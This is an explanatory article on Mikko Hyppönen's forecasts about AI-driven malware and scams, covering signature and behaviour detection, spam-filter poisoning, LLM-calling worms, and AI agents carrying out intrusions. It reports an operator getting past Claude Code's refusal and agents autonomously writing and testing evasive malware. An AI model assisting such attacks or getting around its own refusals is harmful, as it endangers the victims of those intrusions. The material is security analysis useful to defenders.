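# Mikko Hyppönen on AI-powered malware and the AI cyber arms race

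## Hyppönen's career and the automation of malware defence

Mikko Hyppönen (born 1969; often spelled Hypponen in English-language outlets) is a Finnish computer security researcher. From 1991 to 2025 he worked against malware, which is software written to harm, spy on or extort computer users. Since 2018 he has predicted in talks and interviews how criminals will use artificial intelligence. His forecasts have changed several times, but they start from the observation that security companies used machine learning to automate their defences long ago, while criminals were slow to do the same. Machine learning builds a program by fitting it to examples instead of having people write its rules by hand.

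### From Data Fellows to drones

Hyppönen began programming as a teenager and sold his first commercial program at 17. Home computers were so slow that he wrote his games and utilities at the level of the processor's instructions, which taught him to read other people's programs without their source code. In 1991 he was a database programmer at Data Fellows, a Helsinki company that also did some security work, when a virus sample arrived on a floppy disk and his boss gave it to him. In Forcepoint's 2023 podcast episode *The Spark of an AI Article in 1983, with Mikko Hypponen*, he recalled printing the code on a stack of paper and working through it with a pencil for a couple of days.

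Hyppönen stayed with the company for 34 years. It was founded as Data Fellows in 1988 and renamed F-Secure in 1999. In 2022, as VentureBeat reported, it split in two, with the consumer business keeping the F-Secure name and the corporate business becoming WithSecure. Hyppönen went with WithSecure as chief research officer and remained an adviser to F-Secure. By then he no longer spent his days taking malware apart. He received many more speaking invitations after a TED talk in 2011, and he told Forcepoint that his research since then has gone into his presentations.

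The same talk brought calls from publishers. He started a book that year, made little progress writing on planes and in hotels, and wrote most of it during the pandemic. The Finnish edition came out in October 2021 and the English one, *If It's Smart, It's Vulnerable*, in August 2022. According to SC Media's *Mikko Hyppönen*, he said at the launch that he wanted a guide that "your grandma could read and like". The closing part has short sections on artificial intelligence and "smart malware", but he finished the manuscript before ChatGPT appeared. The book predicts that history will remember his generation as the first to go online. By 2023 he thought he had got this wrong and that his generation might instead be remembered as the first with access to AI.

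In June 2025 he announced that he was leaving for Sensofusion, a Finnish company that makes systems for detecting and stopping drones. In SecurityWeek's *Mikko Hypponen Leaves Anti-Malware Industry to Fight Against Drones*, he said that "fighting drones isn't so different from fighting malware" because in both cases the adversary studies the defence and adapts. Iain Thomson of The Register reported that Hyppönen planned to start in August. He continued to give public talks on cyber security. Some later reports still give his old title.

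### Hyppönen's Law

The book's title comes from a tweet of December 2016: "Whenever an appliance is described as being 'smart', it's vulnerable." Hyppönen (2017) argued for this most fully in an article written with Linus Nyman for readers with no background in security. The article uses "smart" to mean connected to a network. A connected washing machine is a computer that also washes clothes, and its maker has become a software company, usually without staff who know how to secure software.

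Hyppönen and Nyman divide the resulting weaknesses into technical problems, which an update can fix, and people problems, which it can't. On the technical side, many devices are hard or impossible to update, and some ship with outdated operating systems. Makers also repeat old mistakes, such as leaving in Telnet, an unencrypted protocol that the computer industry had moved away from some twenty years earlier. The main people problem is that users don't change factory passwords. In October 2016 the Mirai botnet, a network of more than 100,000 appliances hijacked by trying common default usernames and passwords, knocked a significant part of the internet offline for several hours.

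Hyppönen and Nyman doubted that education would be enough. Buyers rarely ask about security, so manufacturers gain little by investing in it. They proposed making manufacturers liable for digital damage, as they already are when a washing machine causes a house fire.

The law is hard to refute if read literally, since almost any sizeable program has some undiscovered flaw. It also doesn't indicate how serious the flaw is or whether anyone will exploit it. It works better as a warning to buyers and makers, which is how he has used it. In 2026 he gave the reason more simply in ICTbusiness' *In the Age of AI, Drones and Ubiquitous Software*: programmers make mistakes, and each added function or connection gives an attacker another place to look. He has since extended the idea to superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field.

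The law implies that some attackers will get in, because connected things will always have vulnerabilities. Hyppönen drew that conclusion in June 2019 in Computer Weekly's *AI-enabled cyber attacks a reality soon, warns Mikko Hypponen*, where he advised companies to assume that every safeguard around the network will fail and to focus on detecting what happens inside it.

### Signatures, behaviour and the flood of samples

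Signature detection, the older way to spot malware, relies on features of samples already seen. An analyst takes a malicious file apart, picks out something distinctive, such as a stretch of code, and adds it to a database that every customer's computer downloads. The method is fast and precise, but somebody has to catch the malware first, and a modest change to the file can remove the feature.

By 2008 malware writers were making such changes on an industrial scale. F-Secure attributed that year's growth in malware to the packing, encryption and obfuscation of existing families, which make an old program look new from outside, according to eWeek's *Malware Avalanche Still Gaining Momentum* (2008). Some servers automated the process. F-Secure's laboratories were then receiving an average of 25,000 samples a day, according to Rediff's *A million computer viruses by end of 2008!* (2008). Two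 years later the company brought almost 150 antivirus experts from 25 countries to Helsinki for a workshop on "Big Numbers", or how to keep up with the volume of malware (F-Secure, 2010).

Behaviour detection gets around the wrapping by recognising malware from what it does on a machine or network, even if its code is new. A program that starts encrypting all of a user's documents is suspicious whatever its file looks like. F-Secure's product for this is DeepGuard. WithSecure's paper *DeepGuard* presents it as a necessary part of security, citing threats such as ransomware and attacks that leave no file on disk. When a user first launches a program, DeepGuard looks it up in an online reputation service. If the service can't confirm that the program is safe, DeepGuard monitors it as it runs and blocks it if it tries to make potentially harmful changes to the system.

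A third approach, anomaly detection, looks for unusual events without determining whether they are harmful. Hyppönen told the trade publication CSO (2023) that the approach had opened the industry to newcomers, who no longer needed the library of known attacks that older firms had spent years assembling. However, most unusual events are harmless. F-Secure collected billions of events a month from customers' computers, and only a fraction were real attacks. The company's *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in cyber security* describes the job of machine learning as reducing these events to a number people can handle.

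Machine learning supports both signatures and behaviour detection. The Register's *Deck the halls with HALs* (2018) found security vendors using it to write malware definitions automatically and to spot patterns of attack.

### The automated loop

Hyppönen has described the whole process in several interviews, and the pieces fit together into a loop.

1. **Samples arrive.** Security companies run honeypots, decoy machines that exist to be attacked, and collect large amounts of network traffic. Automated systems pick out anomalies and save the suspicious files.
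2. **A classifier labels them.** This is a program that has been fitted to many files already marked as malicious or harmless. It compares each new file with what it has learned and gives a verdict.
3. **It refers the doubtful cases.** If the evidence points neither way clearly enough, the file goes to a human analyst.
4. **The analyst's answer improves it.** The analyst decides, then adjusts the system so that it can deal with similar files itself next time.
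5. **The verdict becomes protection.** For malicious files the system builds a detection, tests it and sends it out to customers, all without human help.

The third step makes the arrangement workable because a classifier that had to answer every time would guess on the hard cases, and the guesses would go straight to customers. If the classifier can abstain, people can focus their limited time on those cases. Even if it could classify 99 in every 100 files with confidence, people would still have 6,500 to examine at a volume of 650,000 files a day.

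That total comes from Hyppönen, who told Computer Weekly in June 2018 (*Offensive AI unlikely in the near future, says Mikko Hypponen*) that F-Secure analysed 10,000 to 15,000 samples a day before machine learning and now analysed up to 650,000. He called this 50 times better. The figures are consistent with a 50-fold increase in volume, since they give a factor between 43 and 65, but they don't show that the analysis improved. He gave no rate of missed malware or of harmless programs wrongly blocked, and an inaccurate system could process files just as quickly. Many of the 650,000 samples were presumably near-copies, given how malware writers were inflating the numbers.

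The starting point is vague too. F-Secure was already receiving 25,000 samples a day in April 2008, well above his "before" range, so the range must describe either an earlier period or only the samples that the laboratory managed to analyse. His dates for the company's first use of machine learning don't settle which, because they conflict. He told VentureBeat that it began in 2005, and the "18 years" he gave Forcepoint in 2023 implies the same year, but in 2018 he spoke to Computer Weekly as someone with eight years in the field, which would mean a start around 2010. Andy Patel, who joined the laboratory in 2008, recalled in a blog post for F-Secure that a machine-learning engine called Gemini was already working alongside the behaviour analysis, which supports the earlier date. Hyppönen said the team didn't realise at first that it was building machine learning, which may explain some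 of the confusion. Computers also became much faster over the years he compares, so not all of the gain came from machine learning.

His broader claim, that people alone could no longer do the work, doesn't depend on the exact factor. He told the investment firm Baillie Gifford (*Mikko Hyppönen*, 2023) that replacing the software would take 100,000 researchers. At the 2018 volume, each would have to handle six or seven files a day. He spent days on his first virus, though most files need far less study.

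Automation also made defence faster, which matters more for his forecasts than volume does. When F-Secure's systems blocked a malicious website, he told Forcepoint, the criminals behind it noticed the next morning and registered a new address by hand. He compared the contest to table tennis between a robot and a human, and he expected the attackers to bring their own robot eventually. He also had a commercial interest in this forecast. In the VentureBeat interview, given as the company introduced the WithSecure name, he predicted that its automated response would "shine" once attackers automated. But his laboratory could see how long criminals took to react to each new block, and he based his observation about slow attackers on that.

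### Blocking without a reason

One drawback of the loop, Hyppönen told CSO, is that its decisions are hard to explain. A customer calls to ask why the security software is blocking a program the customer's own company wrote. "We can't answer," he said. "The machine says so." An analyst who wrote a signature could point to the matching code. The learned classifier, which Hyppönen called a black box, weighs a great many features at once, and after years of retraining nobody at the company could say why it had flagged a particular file.

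This hardly matters for most malware, because the people who write it don't dispute the verdict. It matters for false positives, the harmless programs that a detector blocks by mistake, usually because their code or behaviour resembles something harmful. At 650,000 files a day, even an error rate of one in a thousand would produce 650 mistakes daily. Some would affect small software makers, whose products would stop working on their customers' machines. Such a firm can't easily correct a fault that nobody can identify, and it has little basis for contesting the decision.

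Hyppönen said that when the software wrongly flags a program, staff can check it by hand and whitelist it, or add it to a list of files the software will let through. On its page for the detection *Trojan:W32/Malware!DeepGuard*, F-Secure says that a later database update usually fixes a false positive without any action by the user. Users who don't want to wait can submit the file to F-Secure for another look, or exclude it from scanning if they have administrator rights and are certain it is safe.

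Human review makes a person responsible for the final decision and lets the blocked program run again. But it establishes only whether the file is harmful, not why the classifier flagged it, so the developer's next version may be flagged too. It also depends on somebody noticing the error and complaining. Exclusions depend on the user's judgement, and a mistaken one lets real malware run.

Some automated verdicts are less opaque. The DeepGuard page gives a general reason, that the program acts like known trojans (malware posing as something useful), which at least gives a developer a place to start.

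### Poisoning what a system learns from

A system that learns from incoming data is also vulnerable to poisoning, in which opponents feed it misleading examples so that it learns the wrong lesson. Hyppönen gave the spam filter as an example in the 2019 Computer Weekly interview.

A Bayesian spam filter counts how often each word appears in spam and in genuine mail, then combines the counts for all the words in a new message to estimate how likely it is to be spam. Suppose "meeting" appears in 2 of every 100 spam messages and 20 of every 100 genuine ones. If the two kinds of mail are equally common, a message containing "meeting" has, on that word alone, a 2 in 22 chance of being spam, or about 9%. Suppose spammers then send messages full of random ordinary words, with no links or pictures. Users correctly mark them as spam, and the filter updates its counts. Once "meeting" appears in 40 of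 every 100 spam messages, the same calculation gives 40 in 60, or 67%, so the word now counts against any message that contains it. Hyppönen said that filters began flagging legitimate mail this way until they were no longer useful.

Nobody broke into the filter, and the users who trained it labelled every message correctly. Malware defence could be vulnerable in the same way, because its loop also learns from files that attackers send. The analyst in the third step provides some protection, but sees only the cases that the classifier marks as uncertain, and so may miss files that a poisoned classifier gets wrong with high confidence.

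In evasion, unlike poisoning, an attacker doesn't interfere with training but shapes one file or message so that a trained model misclassifies it. Slides by the WithSecure researcher Samuel Marchal place poisoning at the training data and evasion at the stage where the model classifies inputs. Padding spam with innocent words can do both, since it may get one message past the filter and also distort the word counts the filter uses for later messages.

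Hyppönen said in 2019 that criminals were already sending garbage data to security companies' machine-learning systems, though he named no malware classifier that had failed because of it. He distinguished this from attacks built with machine learning, which he had not yet seen outside academic research.

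## Self-rewriting malware and fully automated campaigns

Hyppönen's forecasts about criminals and AI mix three claims. The weakest is that criminals use AI at all, for instance to write a phishing email or a script. A stronger claim is that self-rewriting malware can use a large language model (LLM), an AI system that can write prose and code, to change its own code from copy to copy. The strongest concerns fully automated malware campaigns, in which software detects when defenders block it and adapts without human involvement.

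Nobody now disputes that criminals use AI. In *Agentic AI Malware* (2025), the antivirus veteran Candid Wüest collected malicious scripts that criminals had apparently written with AI, the oldest from April 2024. The security company Sophos reported in *AI Security 2026* (2026) that by mid-2026 criminal forums had channels for sharing prompts, and sellers offered access to ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Sophos added that investigators often can't tell from an attack's traces whether the attacker used AI, so any count of AI-assisted attacks is probably too low.

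### Worms that ask for new code

A worm is malware that copies itself from machine to machine. By January 2024 Hyppönen's team had found three worms that call an LLM, OpenAI's GPT, every time they replicate and get back different code for each target, he said in The Next Web's *Cybersecurity guru Mikko Hyppönen's 5 most fearsome AI threats for 2024* (2024). A signature taken from one copy may not match the next. The worms worked, but they were code published on the code-sharing site GitHub, and the team had found none in a real network.

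He had made a stronger claim in 2023, when he told Forcepoint that "real attacks" by the enemy already included malware that used an LLM on its own code. The two statements conflict unless he was counting published demonstrations as attacks. The January 2024 account is more specific and fits better with what other researchers found later.

Hyppönen pointed out that the worms are vulnerable because they depend on a company's model for their new code. OpenAI can recognise and refuse the requests, which stops the worm from changing. An attacker could avoid this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify, because its maker can't cut off a user. But the worm must then either carry a very large file to each victim or keep contacting a server that the attacker runs. Wüest listed both the large download and the unusual outgoing traffic as things defenders can spot.

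In June 2025 Google found malware that was built on the same idea and seemed to come from criminals. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes PROMPTFLUX, a program that uses Google's Gemini model to generate new code to get past antivirus software. One version was designed to have Gemini rewrite its entire source code every hour. The malware was still in testing. In the samples Google examined, the author had switched off the function that installs the new code, and the program could not compromise a victim's network. Google disabled the accounts and other resources behind it, much as Hyppönen had said OpenAI could do with the worms.

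APT28, a hacking group backed by the Russian government, used PROMPTSTEAL, also known as LameHug, against Ukraine in 2025. Google called it the first malware it had seen querying an LLM in live operations. PROMPTSTEAL prompts a model hosted by Hugging Face for commands that gather documents and system information, then runs whatever the model returns. Wüest noted that it came with 283 access keys, presumably so that it would keep working if it lost a few. However, it doesn't use the model to rewrite itself. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS, the security company CrowdStrike saw no meaningful gain in effectiveness from the AI.

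A third case is PromptLock, ransomware (malware that encrypts files and demands payment) that generates its scripts with an LLM while it runs. The security company ESET announced it in August 2025, but Sophos reports that it was most likely an academic demonstration. Malware that calls an LLM has reached real victims, but none of these cases shows malware successfully rewriting itself in a real attack.

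### The ping-pong race

Hyppönen compares the contest between automated defenses and human attackers to a game of ping-pong between a robot and a human. The attackers need hours or days to respond each time they are blocked. He told VentureBeat in early 2022 that this delay showed criminals had not automated their responses. He expected automation to be obvious when it came, because attackers would suddenly respond immediately.

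He also said the attackers' machine could change web addresses, repackage an attack or reprogram the ransomware itself. In an interview with the German news agency dpa, published in Gillhuber's *Expert expects AI arms race with hackers*, he said that criminals already checked regularly whether antivirus programs stopped their ransomware, and adjusted it if so. Machine learning could automate this process and produce a new version every 15 seconds.

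An illustrative calculation, which is not Hyppönen's, shows how much this could matter. Suppose defenders need time D to block a new version, and attackers replace the version every A. Each version works for the first D of its life and fails for the rest, so the share of the time for which the current version is unblocked is

min(1, D/A).

If D is 5 minutes and A is 6 hours, the share is 5/360, or 1.4%. If A falls to 15 seconds, D/A is 20, so attackers are twenty versions ahead by the time defenders block one, and the share is 100%. To return to 1.4%, defenders would have to block each version in about a fifth of a second.

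The formula assumes that defenders must learn to detect each version separately, as they do with signatures. That assumption does not hold for behaviour detection, because rewritten ransomware still has to encrypt the victim's files. If behaviour detection stops nine in ten versions as soon as they run, at most 10% get through, however fast the attackers rewrite the code. Wüest came to a similar view from practice, where behaviour and reputation checks still caught rewritten malware and too much variation was itself suspicious. To avoid detection, attackers have to change what the malware does, which is harder to automate.

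In May 2026 Sophos found an attacker who had set up about a dozen AI agents (programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks) on a device inside a customer's network. The agents wrote malware, tested it against commercial security products on separate virtual machines and revised it after each round. They produced nearly 80 modules that tried more than 70 ways of avoiding detection. The operator later deployed ransomware and stole data.

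This is close to the routine Hyppönen described to dpa, but much slower than the 15 seconds he cited. Sophos estimated that the agents cut the work from weeks to days, and a person still reviewed the results. The agents' notes described almost complete success against the security products, but Sophos said the evidence didn't fully support this. Sophos found no sign of AI inside the malware that the operator deployed. The finished program therefore avoids the worms' weak point, which is their need to contact a model.

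### Attacks that AI carried out

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025 that a group had used its programming tool Claude Code for espionage against roughly thirty targets. The group was probably Chinese and state-sponsored. CSIS says an AI agent did most of the tasks, from reconnaissance to extracting the data. Sophos puts the case in its most autonomous category, in which "AI acts; human sets the goal".

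CSIS thought a break-in at nine Mexican government agencies in 2025 and 2026 was more representative. A single operator used Claude Code and ChatGPT to search hundreds of servers and refine attacks much faster than one person normally could. Claude Code at first refused to help, but the operator got around the refusal and was running live attacks within 40 minutes. The operator directed every stage, so the campaign was AI-assisted rather than fully automated.

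In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig announced a case it called JadePuffer. *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says* (Constantin, 2026) relayed the claim that this was the first ransomware attack an AI agent had planned and executed from end to end. The agent entered a server through a known flaw, moved to a database, encrypted more than 1,300 configuration records and wrote its own ransom note. When a login failed, it fixed the problem in 31 seconds. *Перша автономна атака ШІ програми-вимагача потребувала контролю людини* (Сизов, 2026) reported that Sysdig's Michael Clark then qualified the story, saying that a person had chosen the victim, set up the servers and supplied database credentials from an earlier break-in.

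On 16 November 2026, Google said its analysts believe they have found the first attack that AI ran with no human involved at any stage, according to Otto (2026) in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*. The system, which they named exploit_agent, compares widely used software before and after a security update to find the flaw the update fixed, then writes an attack on that flaw and launches it against machines that haven't been updated. Stolen data on its server pointed to French media, entertainment and education websites. Matthews (2026), in *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'*, noted that Google did not disclose how many organisations the system had successfully attacked.

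A person still had to set up exploit_agent, since one of its files tells the user where to enter access keys. Once running, it worked alone, so it meets the harder half of the definition of a fully automated campaign. It is less clear whether it meets the other half, adapting to defenders. Otto and Matthews both report that a new security update triggers the system, but neither describes it changing course because a defender has blocked it. JadePuffer's quick repair of a failed login is closer to that kind of adaptation, but a person was directing that operation.

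SecurityWeek reported that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had forecast that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyberattacks" were unlikely before 2027. Google's case came six weeks before then, but it would not count if "advanced" excludes attacks on flaws that the software's makers have already fixed.

CSIS still called autonomous attacks "largely aspirational" in 2026, but JadePuffer and exploit_agent, which its analysis doesn't consider, weaken that judgement. Its other argument, that AI mostly makes existing methods faster and cheaper, is better supported. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, agrees that most attackers still target known, unfixed problems, only faster and at larger scale. CSIS also notes that 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware. An intruder who logs in with a stolen password has no malicious file to rewrite, so much of the ping-pong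 game doesn't apply to such intrusions.

### Seven forecasts

Hyppönen has repeatedly given timeframes for these developments. The dpa interview is undated, but it describes him as head of research at F-Secure, which suggests it predates the WithSecure name, introduced in early 2022.

| When | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018, Computer Weekly | Criminals won't use AI in attacks "any time soon" | Broadly right for several years |
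| June 2019, Computer Weekly | AI-enabled attacks perhaps within a year, crude at first, and soon malware that rewrites itself | Too early; he was still waiting in 2022 |
| Undated, probably by early 2022, Gillhuber | Attackers will soon modify malware automatically, possibly every 15 seconds | Partly right by 2026, at a far slower pace |
| Early 2022, VentureBeat | Ransomware gangs will automate attacks with machine learning within 12 to 24 months | Missed; he said in January 2024 that attackers still worked largely by hand |
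| May 2023, CSO | Complete automation of malware campaigns "in the next couple of months" | Early by about three years |
| January 2024, The Next Web | Fully automated malware is the top security threat of 2024 | No confirmed case that year |
| 2026, ICTbusiness | Attackers seem slightly behind defenders in generative AI | Open; Google reported exploit_agent later that year |

Hyppönen was right about the direction, but after 2018 he consistently expected the change too early. His reasoning also changed. In 2018 he argued that anyone who understood machine learning could get a well-paid honest job, whereas criminals he had met through police work told him they had turned to crime because they couldn't make a living from their skills. A year later he thought easier development tools would let criminals manage without a computer science degree. By early 2022 he reasoned that ransomware gangs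 had enough money to compete with companies for specialists. The analysis firm Chainalysis had identified $602 million in ransomware payments for 2021, at least $180 million of it to a single gang, Conti. In 2023, with powerful LLMs open to the public, he told Forcepoint that the barriers had "completely come down".

In the 2018 interview, Hyppönen said that if AI platforms became widely available and easy to use, criminals would start with simple jobs such as phishing emails. That prediction has proved more accurate than most of the dates he gave. CSIS cites leaked chats in which members of the ransomware group Black Basta routinely discuss using ChatGPT for such jobs. He was also partly right that gangs would hire experts, though he had a different job in mind. Sophos saw a known underground recruiter looking for a prompt engineer, someone who is skilled at instructing AI models but needs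 no training in how to build them.

All four reasons concern what criminals are able to do, so they don't explain why so little happened after 2022, when he was already saying that the technology existed and nobody used it. Axios' *Malware's AI time bomb* said in March 2025 that criminals had little reason to change because phishing, scams and ordinary ransomware still made money. A gang that earns enough by registering a new web address each morning gains little from automating the job. Mandiant, Google's incident response company, said at the time that it had yet to deal with an attack involving truly autonomous AI or adaptable malware.

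Working automation was also harder to build than he implied. When Wüest made an experimental malware agent in 2025, about a fifth of its commands failed and it had trouble recognising when to give up on a task. Better models and lower prices have since made automation more practical, but quality remains uneven. Otto reports that after the makers of the programming language PHP fixed two flaws in October 2026, hundreds of supposed attacks on those flaws appeared within days, and most didn't work.

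### "Good AI" and "bad AI"

Hyppönen told VentureBeat in 2022 that once attackers had "bad AI", only "good AI" could protect their targets. This claim and his forecast that attackers would automate both served his employer's interests.

Hyppönen's statements have not always served his employer's commercial interests, though. In 2018 he called claims that criminals already used AI "marketing hype", and in 2019 he again contradicted security suppliers who made them. F-Secure was selling defences based on machine learning at the time and could have profited from the same claims. He also told Forcepoint that he didn't know whether the defenders' head start would last, calling it "a hope". In 2026, after leaving the antivirus business, he still thought defenders were slightly ahead. Google, Sophos and Sysdig, which reported the newest cases, also have a commercial interest because they sell security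 products.

The claim is half right. Defenders do need automation to keep up with automated attacks, because staff who install updates by hand will regularly be too slow. In June 2026 the US cybersecurity agency CISA cut the time that its directive allows for fixing the most dangerous flaws to three days, citing AI as one reason. That month, attackers exploited a flaw in a product called Ivanti Sentry within 24 hours of the publication of a working demonstration.

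But "only good AI" leaves out other defences. JadePuffer relied on two known flaws and previously stolen credentials, so prompt updates and a changed password could have stopped it. CSIS recommends multifactor authentication, which requires more than a password, and dividing networks into sections so that one break-in doesn't expose everything. Sophos uses LLMs to cut some investigations from hours to minutes, but says they can't replace the behaviour detection that finds one threat among billions of events. exploit_agent looks for machines that lack the latest security update, which a computer can install automatically without AI.

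## Deepfakes and automated scams

Two of the dangers on Hyppönen's list for 2024, deepfakes and deep scams, work by persuading victims to send criminals money, which a security update can't prevent. A deepfake makes a deception more convincing by imitating a real person in AI-made video, images or audio. "Deep scam" is Hyppönen's own term for a scam that uses automation to reach thousands of victims instead of a few. Deep scams can use deepfakes but don't need them.

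### Familiar faces and invented flats

Criminals make deepfakes from recordings of a real person. Ten seconds of audio from a social media post can be enough, according to INTERPOL's *Global Financial Fraud Threat Assessment* (2026). Software then produces new speech or video in that person's likeness, which the criminal uses to make an offer or request that the victim would reject from a stranger. The Next Web illustrated Hyppönen's warning with a TikTok video from October 2023, in which the YouTube star MrBeast seemed to offer new iPhones for $2. The offer was more believable coming from MrBeast because he is famous for giving things away.

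Hyppönen's example of a deep scam was the Tinder Swindler, a conman who took an estimated $10 million from women he met online. He had to write to each woman, support his stories with evidence and remember what he had told her. An LLM could write the messages, an image generator could produce photographs of the life he described, and translation software could help him reach women whose languages he didn't speak. Each tool removes some of the manual work that limited how many people he could deceive at once.

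Hyppönen also described fake holiday flats. Airbnb scammers usually copy their pictures from real listings, and a cautious customer can catch them with a reverse image search, which finds other places where a picture appears online. An AI-generated picture has no original for the search to find. An empty result isn't a reliable warning either, because photographs of a genuine new listing may not appear elsewhere.

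### Three cases and a 3,000% rise

By January 2024, Hyppönen had seen only three financial scams that used convincing deepfakes. He expected the number to grow quickly as the tools became better and cheaper.

Alongside Hyppönen's forecast, The Next Web quoted a finding by Onfido that deepfake fraud attempts rose 3,000% in 2023. Onfido sells identity checks, so it benefits from alarm about deepfakes. The rise means 31 times as many attempts, but without the starting number, it could be from 10 to 310 or from 10,000 to 310,000. The figure also includes failed attempts.

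Hyppönen sounded more sceptical at Sphere, WithSecure's conference in Helsinki. According to SC Media UK's *Mikko*, he doubted claims about how dangerous deepfakes had been so far and said that humans usually operated the scams. He ended by saying that people can't choose only the benefits of a technology. The article is undated, but the talk was probably his closing keynote in 2024, which heise online's *These are the acute dangers of open source AI systems* summarises with the same point.

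In the heise interview at the same conference, he still named deepfakes and deep scams among his practical worries. The two positions are compatible because he doubted the harm so far but worried about future harm. Still, he had predicted rapid growth only months earlier and evidently hadn't seen much of it.

### Ten thousand victims at once

With AI tools, Hyppönen told The Next Web, a fraudster could work on 10,000 victims at once instead of three or four. Automated messages may be much less persuasive than a skilled conman, but the numbers leave a lot of room for failure. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the conman succeeds with half of his targets and the automated scam with one in 200, a hundredth as often:

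- By hand: 4 × 1/2 = 2 successes
- Automated: 10,000 × 1/200 = 50 successes

The automated scam has 25 times as many successes as a conman with four targets, and 33 times as many as a conman with three. The conman's own success rate doesn't affect these ratios because it cancels out. The advantage disappears only if automation's success rate per target is 2,500 times lower than the conman's if he has four targets, or 3,333 times lower if he has three.

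This assumes that 10,000 people are in conversation with the scammer, which may take far more than 10,000 first messages. It also assumes that each success takes the same time and brings in the same amount, although a conman who gives four people his full attention may get much more money from each. The automated conversations can also all fail at once if a platform recognises the script and closes the accounts.

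If banks stop half of the fraudulent payments of each kind, both totals halve and the ratio stays at 25. Payment checks reduce the ratio only if they catch automated scams more often than other scams, for example because many victims of automated scams pay into the same few accounts.

Limited capacity for money laundering could have a larger effect. If the scammer's accounts can take payments from only ten victims before banks freeze them, 50 successful scams yield ten payments, and the advantage falls from 25 to 5. Criminals can buy more capacity, though. INTERPOL describes scam centres in Southeast Asia that use networks in South Asia to launder their proceeds. Police intercept some of the money. INTERPOL's *Over 5,800 arrests, USD 293 million intercepted in global fraud bust* (2026) reports on an operation involving 97 countries, but the $293 million is less than 0.1% of the $442 billion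 that the Global Anti-Scam Alliance estimates the world lost to fraud in 2025.

Comparing automation with one conman also exaggerates the change, because organised criminals already defraud many people at once. INTERPOL says that scam centres involve hundreds of thousands of people, many of them trafficked and forced to defraud others. A group with 2,500 workers, each handling four victims, would reach 10,000 people without any AI, so automation would mainly replace its labour.

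Some scams now resemble what Hyppönen described. F-Secure's *F-Alert Cyber Threats Bulletin February 2026* (2026) describes OPCOPRO, a scam that begins with text messages in which the scammers pose as the bank Goldman Sachs. Victims join a WhatsApp investment group run by two AI-generated characters, "Professor James" and his assistant Lily, while bots form a fake community around them. After several weeks, the scammers press victims to install an app, submit photo ID and a selfie, and deposit money for promised returns of 370% to 700%. The app does no trading and only displays invented figures. The case shows that criminals use the method, but F-Secure gave no number of victims, so it doesn't show whether the method reaches thousands of people.

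### AI in the fraud statistics

The most detailed official figures are in the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. Of the 1,008,597 complaints in 2025, 22,364 (2.2%) were AI-related. These AI-related complaints accounted for $893 million of the $20.9 billion in reported losses.

| Type of crime | AI-related losses | All losses | AI-related share |
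|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | $632 million | $8,649 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $30 million | $3,047 million | 1.0% |
| Fake technical support | $19 million | $2,135 million | 0.9% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | $19 million | $929 million | 2.0% |
| All complaints | $893 million | $20,877 million | 4.3% |

In business email compromise, criminals pose as a manager or supplier to get a company to send them money.

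A complaint counts as "AI-related" if it mentions AI. The label misses victims who never suspected a chatbot, and it can include people who lost money on a supposed AI trading product even if the criminals used no AI. The category also combines text, cloned voices and video, so it doesn't distinguish deepfakes from deep scams. The FBI argues that the gap between $632 million and more than $8 billion in investment fraud shows that many victims don't realise how far AI may be involved. That may be true, but the gap would also exist if most of these scams used no AI.

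AI-related complaints involved an average loss of about $40,000, nearly twice the overall average of $20,699. Most of the difference arises because many of these complaints involve investment fraud, which causes large losses with or without AI. The average investment fraud loss was about $145,000 in AI-related complaints and $118,500 overall. The FBI's comparison tables for older victims go back to 2023 but have no AI figures before 2025, so they can't show whether Hyppönen's predicted growth took place.

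INTERPOL makes a stronger claim, that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times more profitable than other fraud. The figure comes from Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* explains that scams with traceable links to AI vendors took in $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for those without. These amounts are revenue, not profit, and they cover only cryptocurrency scams. Large operations may also be more likely to buy AI tools, in which case the tools don't explain the whole difference. Even if they did, 4.5 is far below the 25 to 33 calculated above.

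*AI Now Drives 55% of Cybercrime in Africa, INTERPOL Finds* (Diarra, 2026) reports that losses there had doubled to $484 million. The gap between 55% of cases in Africa and 2.2% of complaints to the FBI is so large that the two organisations are probably counting different things.

Total fraud losses are inconclusive because many things besides AI affect them. They rose 26% in the United States in 2025 but fell in Singapore and Hong Kong. In October 2026, INTERPOL's chief information security officer, Bjørn Watne, said that AI mainly adds speed and scale to existing techniques and lets scammers target several victims at once, according to RYT9's *อินเตอร์โพลเตือน AI ทำให้ภัยคุกคามไซเบอร์รุนแรงขึ้น*. His more modest view is close to Hyppönen's idea of a deep scam, though without the figure of 10,000.

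### Hong Kong's few, expensive deepfakes

Hong Kong's authorities have published separate counts of deepfake scams, and the city also had the best-known company case. In early 2024, a finance worker at a multinational firm there joined a video conference with a senior executive and other colleagues, all of them deepfakes. The firm lost HK$200 million (about US$26 million). The Star's *Age of deepfakes means Internet users must be more alert than ever* (2025) identifies the senior executive as the CEO, while Lo (2024), in the South China Morning Post, says it was the chief financial officer. The fake colleagues probably helped the scam succeed, since an employee who doubts one face on a call may be reassured by several more.

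Lo reported that Hong Kong's losses to online scams rose from HK$1.61 billion in the first five months of 2023 to HK$2.2 billion in the same period of 2024, although the number of reports grew by less than 1%. The HK$200 million case alone would account for about a third of the increase.

The number of cases in Hong Kong stayed small. In June 2024 the city's security chief, Chris Tang, said there had been three deepfake video scams since 2023, according to The Standard's *Hong Kong sees three deepfake video scams since last year* (2024). In one, a gang tried to fool lenders' identity checks by using face-swapping software to apply for online loans worth HK$200,000. That same month, a lawmaker's question published in the Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9* cited a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in the city, though a rise that large is easy to reach from a very small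 base.

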